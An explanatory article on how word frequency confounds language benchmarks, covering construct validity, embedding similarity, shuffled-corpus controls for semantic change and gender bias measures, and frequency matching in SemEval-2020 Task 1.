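# Word frequency and other shortcuts in language benchmarks

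## How a benchmark can reward the wrong thing

A language benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare computer systems that process text. The items may be words to rank, sentences to judge or exam questions to answer. Each item normally has a gold label, the answer that counts as correct, which usually comes from human judgments. When a system's answers match the gold labels, researchers credit it with the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

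A benchmark can reward the wrong thing if some property of its items, other than the one it is meant to test, correlates with the right answers. A system that follows that property will also score well. Word frequency is the best documented case. A system can count words without understanding them, most computer representations of words encode frequency, and common words differ in meaning from rare ones. Researchers have found that frequency affects measures of meaning change and gender bias, methods for telling general words from specific ones, and models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

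### What a score is evidence of

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so the value of the score depends on how well the problems represent it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of traits such as personality, which also can't be observed directly. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical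 tests to compare results.

Validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, as the psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). The same score can therefore support one claim and fail to support another. Messick used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for what happens when extraneous clues let some people answer correctly in ways unrelated to the ability being tested, which makes their scores too high. It also occurs when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know.

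*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) requires that benchmarks for the same ability agree and that the pattern of scores separate that ability from others. Agreement alone can't rule out that the benchmarks reward the wrong thing, since two benchmarks with the same clue in their items will agree because of the clue rather than the ability.

Gold labels have weaknesses too. In SemEval-2020 Task 1, a contest to detect words whose meanings had changed, annotators judged how closely pairs of usages were related, and the organisers clustered those judgments and applied thresholds to produce the labels. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluator* that the labels depend on all of these choices, and that agreement between annotators was only about 0.52 for English and 0.60 for German.

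Researchers judge whether a score is impressive by comparing it with that of a baseline, a deliberately simple method such as random guessing. A frequency baseline answers every item from word counts alone. If it does as well as an elaborate system, the system's score is little evidence that the system uses anything more than word counts.

### Word frequency and what goes with it

Corpus frequency is how often a word occurs in a body of text, or corpus, and it varies enormously from word to word. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank: f = C / r^α, where r is the rank, C is a constant and α is close to 1. If the most common word in a corpus occurs 60,000 times, the second should occur about 30,000 times, the thousandth 60 and the ten-thousandth 6. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularised the law, but Linders and Louwerse note in *Zipf’s law revisited*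 (2022) that Jean-Baptiste Estoup had reported the regularity before him. The law is an approximation. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts* (2016), Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 texts, and one version fitted over 40% of them across the whole range of frequencies.

When counts vary this widely, the differences between them are misleading. A word that occurs 60,000 times and one that occurs 59,000 times are about equally common, yet the gap between them is far larger than the count of the thousandth most common word. Researchers therefore usually compare the logarithms of counts, which turn equal ratios into equal steps. On the Zipf scale, which Gfeller, Stoll and colleagues (2025) use in *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns*, each step up is a tenfold increase in frequency.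 A word that occurs 0.01 times per million words has the value 1, and a word that occurs 100,000 times per million has the value 8.

Frequent words also tend to be shorter and to have more senses. Casas, Hernández-Fernández and colleagues (2019), in *Polysemy and Brevity versus Frequency in Language*, took words from recorded conversations between children and adults. They compared each word's frequency in Wikipedia with its length and with its number of senses in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. For English, the rank correlation (a measure from −1 to 1, worked through below) was about 0.42 between frequency and number of senses, and between −0.20 and −0.24 for frequency and number of letters. The correlations had the same signs in Dutch and Spanish. The ordinary Pearson correlation between frequency and senses in English was only 0.06 to 0.07. It measures fit to a straight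 line and can be dominated by a few enormous counts, so on its own it would have hidden most of the relationship.

The usual explanation for why frequent words are short is that this saves people effort. Frequent words also tend to have more senses, but there the cause could run either way. Gfeller and colleagues mention that frequent use may help a word pick up new meanings, and that a word with many meanings may be used more often because it fits more situations.

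General words also tend to be more frequent than specific ones. Every poodle is a dog, so a writer can use "dog" almost wherever "poodle" would do, and in many other places. *Zipf's Law and Avoidance of Excessive Synonymy* (2007) hypothesizes in an appendix that a word's frequency is proportional to the extent of its meaning. If so, the frequencies of specific words that together cover a general word's meaning should add up to the general word's frequency. For Russian flower names, the sum is very close to the frequency of the word for "flower", but sets of specific words that clearly cover a general word's whole meaning are rare.

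*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) makes a broader comparison, using WordNet pairs of a specific verb (the hyponym) and a more general one (the hypernym), such as "whisper" and "talk". On the paper's frequency scale, the general verbs averaged 12.18 and the specific ones 4.13. These appear to be averages of plain frequencies, not logarithms, so a few very common verbs may account for much of the gap. As one would expect, the general verbs were more frequent on average, which is why the more frequent word in a pair is a decent guess at the more general one.

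### Words as lists of numbers

Many of these systems represent a word by an embedding, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. This relies on the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. In the simplest version, the numbers are counts of neighbouring words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example from Wikipedia in which "digital" has "data" nearby 1,683 times and "computer" 1,670 times, while "information" has them nearby 3,982 and 3,325 times. With just those two counts, each word can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow from the origin, to (1683, 1670) for "digital" and (3982, 3325) for "information".

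The arrows differ a good deal in length, about 2,371 against 5,188, but they point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures direction only. One multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

(1683 × 3982 + 1670 × 3325) / (2371 × 5188) ≈ 0.996

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, here 0.004, and researchers take a small distance to mean that two words are close in meaning. With "pie" as a third context word, "cherry" can be compared too. It appears near "pie" 442 times, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" twice. The cosine between "cherry" and "information" is 0.018, so their distance is 0.982. Modern embeddings consist of about fifty to a thousand learned numbers instead of raw counts, but researchers compare them with the same formula.

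Jurafsky and Martin explain that the similarity measure divides by vector length because frequent words have longer vectors. A frequent word has more neighbours and higher counts with each of them, so without the division it would look similar to everything. The division removes the effect of length, but frequency can still affect the result because a rare word's direction is estimated from a handful of observations and a common word's from thousands.

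### A good score from six invented words

Suppose annotators rate six words from 0 to 10 for how general their meanings are, and a system gives the same words generality scores between 0 and 1. The words and numbers are made up.

| Word | Count | Gold score | System score | Rank by count | Gold rank | System rank | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| velm | 82,000 | 9.1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
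| plost | 75,000 | 8.4 | 0.78 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| sorrin | 1,100 | 6.0 | 0.45 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| quade | 950 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| tebble | 14 | 2.1 | 0.20 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| mirch | 12 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The gold scores and the system's scores are on different scales, so the natural comparison is between rankings. Spearman correlation does this. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a word's gold rank and its system rank, and n is the number of words, then (when there are no ties)

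ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 36/210 ≈ 0.83

Taking logarithms of the counts would change nothing here, since it leaves the ranks as they are.

The system's high correlation of 0.83 comes entirely from pairs of words in different frequency bands. The six words fall into three bands, two very common, two middling and two rare. Of the fifteen possible pairs, the system puts twelve in the same order as the annotators did, and all twelve combine words from different bands. It gets the other three pairs wrong, where the counts are nearly equal and frequency gives almost no help. A frequency baseline that simply ranks the words by count scores higher, at 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94, because it differs from the gold ranking only in the last two places.

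### Three relations

The table contains three different correlations, which are easy to run together.

The correlation between word frequency and the gold labels is 0.94. This is a property of the benchmark, so it can be calculated before any system exists. The correlation between frequency and the system's outputs is 0.89 (1 − 24/210), which describes how the system behaves on these words and can be calculated without gold labels. A leaderboard shows only the correlation between the outputs and the gold labels, which is 0.83.

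A shortcut is a feature that predicts the gold labels without being the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. A benchmark can contain a shortcut that no system has yet used. Frequency bias means that a system's outputs follow word frequency, whether or not the right answers do. In *More than just Frequency?* (2021), for instance, nearly all of the methods for picking the more general of two words made predictions that correlated highly with word frequency, a correlation that doesn't depend on the correct answers. When frequency is related to both the gold labels and the outputs, it is a confound, and a high score has more than one possible explanation.

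The stronger the correlations of word frequency with the gold labels and with the system's outputs, the more they can account for the correlation between outputs and gold labels. If the first two correlations are a and b, the third must lie within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab. For the invented words, it must be at least 0.68, whatever else goes into the system's scores. If a and b are both 0.5, it could be anything from −0.5 to 1. Modest correlations with frequency are a reason to look further, but they do not explain away a high score on their own.

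The same structure appears outside language. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) tell a story about rats that apparently navigated a maze by distinguishing subtle differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the positions changed. The paper uses "shortcut" for the rule a system follows and "shortcut opportunities" for the features of the data that make such a rule possible. Each needs its own evidence, because a network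 trained on these pictures could have used shape instead of position.

Frequency is harder to control for than paint or position. The experimenters could change the smell of a maze, but general words really are more frequent on the whole, in the language and not just in one badly made test. A system that judged generality perfectly would therefore also produce outputs that correlate with frequency. On the six invented words, its correlation would be 0.94, higher than the 0.89 of the system that failed on every close pair. So a correlation between outputs and frequency cannot by itself show that a system lacks the ability. Showing that requires items for which frequency gives the wrong answer, or a setting in which what is being measured is known to be absent.

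## Semantic change and gender bias measured in shuffled text

Researchers can use shuffled text to test methods for measuring semantic change. If they scatter a century of books at random across its ten decades, each word keeps its total count, but its uses in each decade are a random draw from the same pool. No word can change its meaning between these decades, so any change they measure comes from the method. Researchers first applied this check to two proposed laws of semantic change, and later a version of it to measures of gender bias.

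### Two laws of meaning change

Lexical semantic change is change in a word's meanings between two periods. In the early twentieth century, "broadcast" meant scattering seed, but with the rise of radio and television it came to mean transmitting signals. Linguists had mostly studied such cases a few at a time. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) looked for patterns across whole vocabularies and proposed two laws: frequent words change more slowly than rare ones (the law of conformity), and words with many meanings change faster than equally frequent words with few (the law of innovation).

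Hamilton and colleagues used six collections of text in English, French, German and Chinese, the oldest starting in 1800, and learned a separate set of word embeddings for each decade. Vectors from different decades can't be compared directly, because the axes of each set are oriented arbitrarily. They therefore rotated each decade's vectors together to fit the next decade's as closely as possible (orthogonal Procrustes alignment), which leaves the distances within a decade unchanged. They measured a word's rate of change as the cosine distance between its vectors in consecutive decades.

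This measure does pick up real change. Of the ten English words with the largest distances between the 1900s and the 1990s, the paper counts seven as genuine shifts in meaning. The embeddings behind the laws came from skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), a variant of word2vec, which learns vectors by training a small neural network to predict the words around each word.

To derive the laws, they related each word's rate of change Δ to its frequency f and a polysemy score d:

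Δ(w) ∝ f(w)^β₁ × d(w)^β₂

The estimates of β₁ ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 across the collections, and those of β₂ from 0.08 to 0.53. The logarithms of the distances were standardised before fitting, so the coefficients are not literal exponents, but their signs have the same meaning as an exponent's would.

A word's polysemy score is higher when the words that occur near it rarely occur near each other. "Mail" and "letter" both occur near "postage" and near each other, so "postage" scores low. The words around "still" rarely occur together, so "still" scores high. The score correlated with word frequency at between 0.45 and 0.8, so it was interpreted only after controlling for frequency.

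They also saw that a common word's vector might look more stable from decade to decade only because it was trained on more data. They gave this as their reason for using word2vec instead of SVD (explained below). They started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors, which they believed avoided the problem.

### A century of fiction with the history removed

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested the laws on English fiction from Google Books. They drew 10 million five-word snippets for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them by decade. For the shuffled control, they redistributed the snippets at random, so that every "decade" contained text from the whole century. For a second control, they used only text from 1999, since meanings presumably don't change within a year. They took 30 random samples of 10 million snippets each and averaged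 the cosine distances between a word's vectors across the samples.

They represented words in three ways, each built from the one before. The first is raw counts of neighbouring words. The second is positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI, which compares each count with chance:

PPMI(w, c) = max( log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ], 0 )

Here P(w, c) is the share of all neighbouring pairs that consist of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares of the two words. If each word makes up one in a thousand words, they would form one pair in a million by chance. If they actually form one pair in 50,000, the ratio is 20 and the PPMI is log 20, or about 3.0. Pairs that occur no more often than expected by chance get a PPMI of zero.

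A PPMI vector has one number for each of the 100,000 context words, and most are zero. Singular value decomposition (SVD) compresses these vectors by factoring the whole table of PPMI values into UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions and Σ gives the weight of each direction, largest first. Keeping only the 300 directions with the largest weights gives each word a vector of 300 numbers, its row in the shortened UΣ.

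In the 1999 samples, apparent change correlated with word frequency as follows.

| Representation | Correlation with frequency |
| --- | --- |
| Counts | −0.915 |
| PPMI | −0.295 |
| PPMI followed by SVD | −0.793 |

Text from a single year was enough to produce a strong "law of conformity". PPMI removed most of the effect, but compressing the PPMI vectors with SVD brought it back. To find out why, Dubossarsky and colleagues compared each word's PPMI vector before and after SVD, and found that SVD distorts the vectors of rare words more than those of frequent ones.

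They then compared the real century with the shuffled one.

| | Genuine history | Shuffled history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of change with frequency, SVD | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variance explained by frequency, SVD | 67% | 56% |
| Variance explained by frequency and polysemy, SVD | 68% | 60% |
| Variance explained by frequency, PPMI only | 8% | 0% |

The two correlations are practically identical, although the genuine corpus contained more change. Its average distances were larger, and those in the shuffled corpus were the same from decade to decade. The percentages come from a regression that also allows each word its own baseline, and they differ by 11 points. Adding polysemy to frequency explained hardly anything more in either corpus. The PPMI row is perhaps the paper's best evidence that frequency has some real effect, since the control is clean, but the effect is small. Dubossarsky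 and colleagues similarly concluded that frequency probably matters for semantic change, but much less than the 2016 results suggested.

The argument has a gap because these figures are for SVD, the method that Hamilton and colleagues had avoided for this very reason. A footnote in *Outta Control* mentions similar results for word2vec in the 1999 samples but gives no numbers.

### Why a word seems to move when its meaning does not

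Let x and y be a word's vectors in two independent samples of the same kind of text, both scaled to length 1. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that the average distance between x and y equals the word's sampling variance (the amount by which its vector varies from sample to sample) rather than zero.

1. The squared distance between them is ‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y = 2 − 2x·y. Since both have length 1, x·y is their cosine, so the squared distance is twice the cosine distance.
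2. In any one coordinate, x and y are independent draws from the same distribution. The expected square of the difference between two such draws is twice the variance. Over all coordinates, the expected squared distance is therefore 2 Σ Var(xᵢ).
3. Equating the two expressions and halving gives E[cosine distance] = Σ Var(xᵢ).

This holds however one makes the vectors. The distance would be zero only if the vector came out the same every time.

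The second part of the proof, on count vectors, treats a word's n neighbours as n independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities and expands the expected distance as a series. The leading term that depends on n makes the distance fall as n grows, so a common word has a smaller expected distance than a rare one.

For example, suppose a word always has either "bread" or "wine" beside it, each half the time. If each sample contains the word once, its vector is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The vectors from two samples are the same half the time, at distance 0, and different half the time, at distance 1, so the expected distance is 0.5.

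With two occurrences, the counts are (2, 0) a quarter of the time, (1, 1) half the time and (0, 2) a quarter of the time. With probability 1/8, one of two samples is (2, 0) and the other is (0, 2), and the distance between them is 1. With probability 1/2, exactly one sample is (1, 1), and the distance is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. Otherwise the samples are identical and the distance is 0. The expected distance is therefore 0.125 + 0.146 = 0.271. Adding the variances of the two coordinates, about 0.136 each, gives the same answer.

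| Occurrences per sample | Expected cosine distance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.171 |
| 100 | about 0.01 |
| 10,000 | about 0.0001 |

For a word whose meaning never changes, the distance is close to 1/n when the word's count n is large. This is a power law with a negative exponent, the same form as the law of conformity. Hamilton and colleagues excluded words with fewer than 500 occurrences per decade. A minimum count like this removes the noisiest words, but distance still falls as count rises among the rest.

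Noise also distorts comparisons between words that really change. Suppose two words undergo the same shift, which would give a distance of 0.005 with unlimited text. If one word occurs 100 times in each period and the other 10,000 times, their expected distances are about 0.015 and 0.005, so the rarer word seems to have changed three times as much.

Polysemy also affects the expected distance. If the invented word had four equally likely neighbours instead of two, the expected distance at 100 occurrences would be about 0.03 instead of 0.01. *Outta Control* also shows that, under certain conditions on how a word's contexts divide among its meanings, more meanings give a larger expected distance. Sampling noise alone can therefore bias the data towards both laws.

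A distance between word vectors is hard to interpret without an estimate of its noise. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides one for GloVe, a method that fits word vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. If the context vectors are held fixed, each word's vector is the solution to a weighted regression, and the errors of that regression give the vector's variance. In twentieth-century American English, the variance fell smoothly as word frequency rose. Researchers can use this variance to put an interval around the similarity of two words, or to test whether two bias scores differ by more than noise.

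### What remains when the noise is reduced

Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Out*, suspected that rotating one decade's vectors onto the next adds noise beyond that from sampling. They avoided the rotation by tagging each word under study with its decade, so that "computer" in 1920s text became "computer_1920", and training one set of embeddings on all the decades together. They left context words untagged, which put all the tagged words in a single space.

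They also estimated real change by subtracting the average distance in shuffled text, which contains only noise, from the average in genuine text, which contains both real change and noise. For American English from 1920 to 1970, the word2vec estimate was 0.033 with rotation and 0.059 without it. PPMI vectors need no rotation because their columns are already the same context words, and tagging raised their estimate only from 0.028 to 0.033. Most of the improvement for word2vec therefore seems to come from dropping the rotation.

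A direct reply on the law of conformity came from Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, a master's thesis in physics. Training the same method twice on the same text gives somewhat different vectors. Rettenmeier trained 32 sets of embeddings for each of 20 decades of American English, aligned them and averaged them. He did the same for a control in which he pooled the decades and split the text at random into 20 batches. The table gives the share of variance in apparent change that frequency explained. (FastText is a relative of word2vec that builds vectors from parts of words.)

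| Method | Sets averaged | Genuine history | Random batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 1 | 30% | 7% |
| word2vec | 32 | 31% | 0% |
| GloVe | 1 | 61% | 45% |
| GloVe | 32 | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 1 | 20% | 11% |
| fastText | 32 | 35% | 8% |

Averaging reduced the effect of frequency in the control but left it unchanged or increased it in the genuine corpus. This is good evidence that the law of conformity is not purely an artefact, at least for American English. The strength of the real relation is unclear, since estimates from the three methods differ by a factor of two. Averaging also cannot remove every kind of noise. The 32 sets for a decade all come from the same text, so they share any sampling error in that text, and with GloVe, frequency still accounted for a quarter of the variance in the control.

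A gap between genuine and shuffled text shows that the decades differ in a way related to frequency, but not necessarily in what words mean. The same pattern appears when the texts being compared come from the same period. *Words are Malleable* (2017) compared Labour and Conservative speeches in the British parliament under Margaret Thatcher and found that the law of conformity held strongly between the two parties. In *Dialectograms*, Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues (2023) compared Democratic and Republican forums on Reddit over the same years and found a correlation of −0.51 between a word's frequency and the distance between its two vectors. They thought it unlikely that frequency itself determines how differently two communities use a word, and suspected that the correlation came from the embeddings. They removed the direction in the vector space most closely tied to frequency, but the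 correlation remained.

Recent systems use contextual embeddings, which give a word a separate vector each time it occurs, but Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026), in *Beyond frequency measures*, still describe the link between frequency and meaning change as debated. They studied terms in astrophysics and language-processing abstracts, and their best-performing distance correlated at 0.65 and 0.69 with growth in a term's popularity. They then shuffled the period labels of each term's occurrences 1,000 times and scored the term by how rarely shuffling produced as large a distance. The correlations with popularity growth dropped to 0.16 and 0.26, but those with a statistical test for rising frequency rose to 0.49 and 0.55, as expected, since a shift of a given size is easier to detect in a term with more occurrences. Shuffling can show that a difference is probably not noise, but the significance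 of that difference doesn't measure how much a word has changed.

### Frequency in the direction of a vector

Rare words have noisier vectors, but frequency also affects vectors systematically. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, isolated this effect by splitting words into artificial copies. They replaced about half the occurrences of "squad" in Wikipedia with one made-up word, a quarter with another, an eighth with a third, and so on. The copies had nearly the same contexts but different frequencies.

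The copies' vectors grew longer with frequency, and their direction changed gradually from the most common copy to the rarest. If embeddings captured context alone, the vectors would have been the same apart from noise. Because direction also changes, dividing by length does not remove the influence of frequency. The experiment used one version of word2vec, with its usual subsampling of very common words switched off to make the effect easier to see.

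### Gender bias in text without associations

This second effect matters for measures of social bias. Social scientists use embeddings to estimate how strongly a body of text associates, say, an occupation with women or with men. A common measure takes a target word x, a set A of female words and a set B of male words, and computes

Bias(x) = mean of cos(x, a) over A − mean of cos(x, b) over B

A positive score means x lies closer to the female words. If its average cosine is 0.30 with the female words and 0.25 with the male ones, its bias is +0.05.

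Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested this measure on English Wikipedia in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. Their female and male word sets contained eight words each, such as "she", "woman" and "daughter" in one and "he", "man" and "son" in the other. They trained GloVe and SGNS embeddings and scored a vocabulary of 222,144 words. Frequent words tended to score as male with both methods, and rare words also tended to score as female with GloVe.

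Common words might really occur in more male contexts in Wikipedia, which would explain this pattern. To test that explanation, the researchers made five versions of the corpus with every word at a random position and averaged each word's scores across them. In these texts, "nurse" occurs near "she" no more often than expected by chance. Average male bias still grew with frequency for both methods, and its effect size was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Effect size here is a group's average bias divided by its spread, so a large value means that the words lean consistently in one direction, but not necessarily that they lean far. Among rare words, GloVe again gave female bias on average and SGNS a slight male bias.

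They compared this with a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the quantity inside PPMI before the negative values are set to zero. It subtracts the target's PMI with the male words from its PMI with the female words, which simplifies to

Bias(x) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

P(x | A) is the probability of finding x near a female word. In shuffled text, x is equally likely to appear near any word, so the probabilities for female and male words should match and the logarithm should be zero, whatever the frequencies. The results came close to this, with no clear relation between the PMI measure and frequency, but a slight male bias throughout.

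The trouble with embeddings probably comes from a difference in frequency between the two sets of words being compared. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million. If embeddings place words of similar frequency near each other, common target words will lie closer to the more common set. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested this by deleting random sentences that contained "he" until it was rarer than "she". The remaining sentences used "he" in the same ways as before. With GloVe, frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". They found similar distortions when comparing "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor".

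In the same paper they trained embeddings on shuffled Wikipedia with 78 combinations of method and settings, and similarity depended on frequency in every one. For SGNS, the two directions along which the vectors varied most both correlated with frequency. Shuffling had removed the associations between words, so frequency was the main thing that still distinguished one word from another.

The gender study covers only one English corpus, treats gender as binary and trains the embeddings with default settings. Nobody has gold labels for how biased a word's use in Wikipedia is, so the study could not test which measure is more accurate. The shuffled result also does not show how much of the bias measured in real text is spurious. The PMI measure is noisy for rare words, and it counts only direct co-occurrence, so it can miss an association expressed through synonyms of the chosen words.

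The distortion can still affect conclusions about people. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas to measure whether each area's embeddings placed typically Black names closer to unpleasant words than they placed typically White names. The scores correlated at 0.23 with residents' average result on a test of implicit racial bias, and controlling for poverty, education, population and region barely changed the correlation. Controlling for how often Black names occurred relative to White ones reduced it to 0.06, which was no longer statistically significant.

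Their explanation is that positive words are more common than negative ones, so rare names end up near negative words. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so those areas seemed more prejudiced. When they controlled for name frequency, none of the five outcomes they examined kept a significant relation to the scores. For residential segregation, though, the coefficient was −0.12 both with the ordinary controls and with name frequency, so the loss of significance there is weak evidence that name frequency was responsible.

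Researchers can check for this problem by comparing words of similar frequency. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a main estimate of −0.194 for 2,924 words, controlling for frequency, and a separate estimate for each fifth of the words, from rarest to most common. These five estimates range from −0.155 to −0.246 and are all significant, so differences in word frequency are unlikely to account for the result.

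## SemEval-2020 Task 1: matched words, biased systems

Shuffled text can expose the errors of a method for measuring semantic change, but it contains no real changes. To test how well a method finds real changes, researchers need words whose histories they know. Until 2020, almost every paper used its own set of words and its own way of scoring. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) describes the first competition to test many systems on one benchmark. One of the organisers was Haim Dubossarsky, who had earlier used shuffled text to test the law of conformity. The organisers paired words that had changed with stable words of similar frequency, so that frequency would not reveal which words had changed, but the predictions of many systems still correlated with frequency.

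### Two periods in four languages

For each language, the teams received text from an earlier and a later period and a list of target words.

| Language | Earlier text | Later text | Target words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1810–1860, 6.5 million words | 1960–2010, 6.7 million | 37 |
| German | 1800–1899, 70.2 million | 1946–1990, 72.3 million | 48 |
| Latin | 200 BC to the start of the Christian era, 1.7 million | the two thousand years since, 9.4 million | 40 |
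| Swedish | 1790–1830, 71 million | 1895–1903, 110 million | 31 |

In the binary task, systems decided whether each target word had gained or lost a sense between the two periods. In the graded task, they ranked the words by how much their meanings had changed. The teams had no labelled examples to learn from, and the organisers kept the gold labels secret until the competition ended. Thirty-three teams submitted 186 sets of predictions.

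### From judgments to a score

The gold labels came from about 100,000 human judgments. For English, German and Swedish, the organisers took up to 100 uses of a target word from each period and showed them to annotators in pairs. The annotators rated how closely the word's meanings in the two uses were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). Two hundred uses make 19,900 possible pairs, too many to judge, so the annotators judged a selection of pairs in rounds that linked the uses together.

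An algorithm then grouped the uses into clusters, which stand for senses. It subtracted 2.5 from each rating, so that 3 and 4 became positive and 1 and 2 negative, and searched for the grouping with the least conflict. A positive pair split between two clusters counts as conflict, and so does a negative pair inside one cluster. Suppose three uses of "cell" refer to prison cells and a fourth to a phone, and annotators give 4 to every pair of prison uses and 1 to every pair that includes the phone use. Putting all four uses in one cluster leaves three negative pairs inside it, and each adds 1.5 to the conflict, for a total of 4.5. Moving the phone use to its own cluster reduces the conflict to zero.

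Latin has no native speakers, and the Latin annotators found pairs of excerpts hard to compare, so they instead rated 30 uses of each word from each period against dictionary definitions. Only one annotator rated each word.

Counting the uses in each cluster gives a word's sense frequencies in the two periods. The Swedish word "ledning", whose meanings include leadership and cable, has four clusters:

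| Cluster | Earlier uses | Later uses | Earlier share (p) | Later share (q) | Average share (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58 | 52 | 0.935 | 0.722 | 0.829 |
| 2 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

The graded score is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of shares:

G = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

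A cluster with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum for that period. The first sum is 0.160 and the second 0.068, so G = √0.114 ≈ 0.34. The score would be 0 if the shares were the same in both periods and 1 if the periods had no senses in common.

For the binary label, a word has gained a sense if the cluster has at most two uses in the earlier sample and at least five in the later one. Losing a sense is the reverse. The second cluster of "ledning" went from 0 to 14, so the word counts as changed. The single use in the fourth cluster is too little to matter, since it could be a sampling accident or an annotator's mistake. (For Latin, with its smaller samples, one use was enough if the other period had none.)

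A word's binary and graded labels don't always match. German "Eintagsfliege" means a mayfly or a short-lived success. One of its two main clusters grew from 12 uses to 85 while the other shrank from 45 to 6, which gives a graded score of 0.66, almost twice that of "ledning". But neither sense appeared or disappeared, so its binary label is "unchanged".

### Matching changed words with stable ones

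The organisers began with 100 to 200 words that historical and etymological dictionaries listed as having changed meaning in the right period. One annotator read 50 uses of each word from each period and discarded the words with no visible change in meaning. For each remaining word, the organisers picked a control word with the same part of speech and a similar change in frequency between the two periods. They checked by hand that the control word's meaning had been stable.

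For Latin, they gave an exact rule. The control word's frequency had to be within a certain percentage of the changed word's frequency in each period. They raised this tolerance until they found a control word, ending between 3% and 15%. If a changed word occurs 200 times in the earlier text and 1,000 times in the later one, a 3% tolerance allows control words with 194 to 206 earlier occurrences and 970 to 1,030 later ones. At 15%, the ranges are 170 to 230 and 850 to 1,150.

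The organizers' stated aim was to keep systems with a frequency bias from getting artificially high scores. To check the result, they correlated the gold scores with each target word's frequency change (the absolute difference between the logarithms of its frequencies in the two periods) and its minimum frequency (the lower of the two frequencies).

| | Binary: frequency change | Binary: minimum frequency | Graded: frequency change | Graded: minimum frequency |
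| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | −0.18 | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| German | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Latin | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.39 | −0.13 |
| Swedish | −0.04 | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.13 |

Schlechtweg and colleagues describe the frequency statistics as "roughly balanced", which is fair for German but less so for English and especially Latin, where words whose frequency had changed more also tended to have higher graded scores. Some of the matched pairs were lost because the organisers dropped target words that annotators found too hard to judge. In the final lists, 65% of the Latin words had changed meaning, but only 26% of the Swedish ones. Matching was also based only on whether a word had changed meaning, so frequency could still vary with the degree of change among the changed words.

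### What word counts alone could score

The organisers ran a frequency baseline that measured change as the absolute difference in each target word's relative frequency between the two periods. Its average accuracy in the binary task was 0.439. Labelling every word as unchanged gave 0.576, and the best system, from the team UWB, reached 0.687. In the graded task, the baseline's average Spearman correlation with the gold ranking was −0.083, compared with 0.527 for the best system, from the team UG_Student_Intern.

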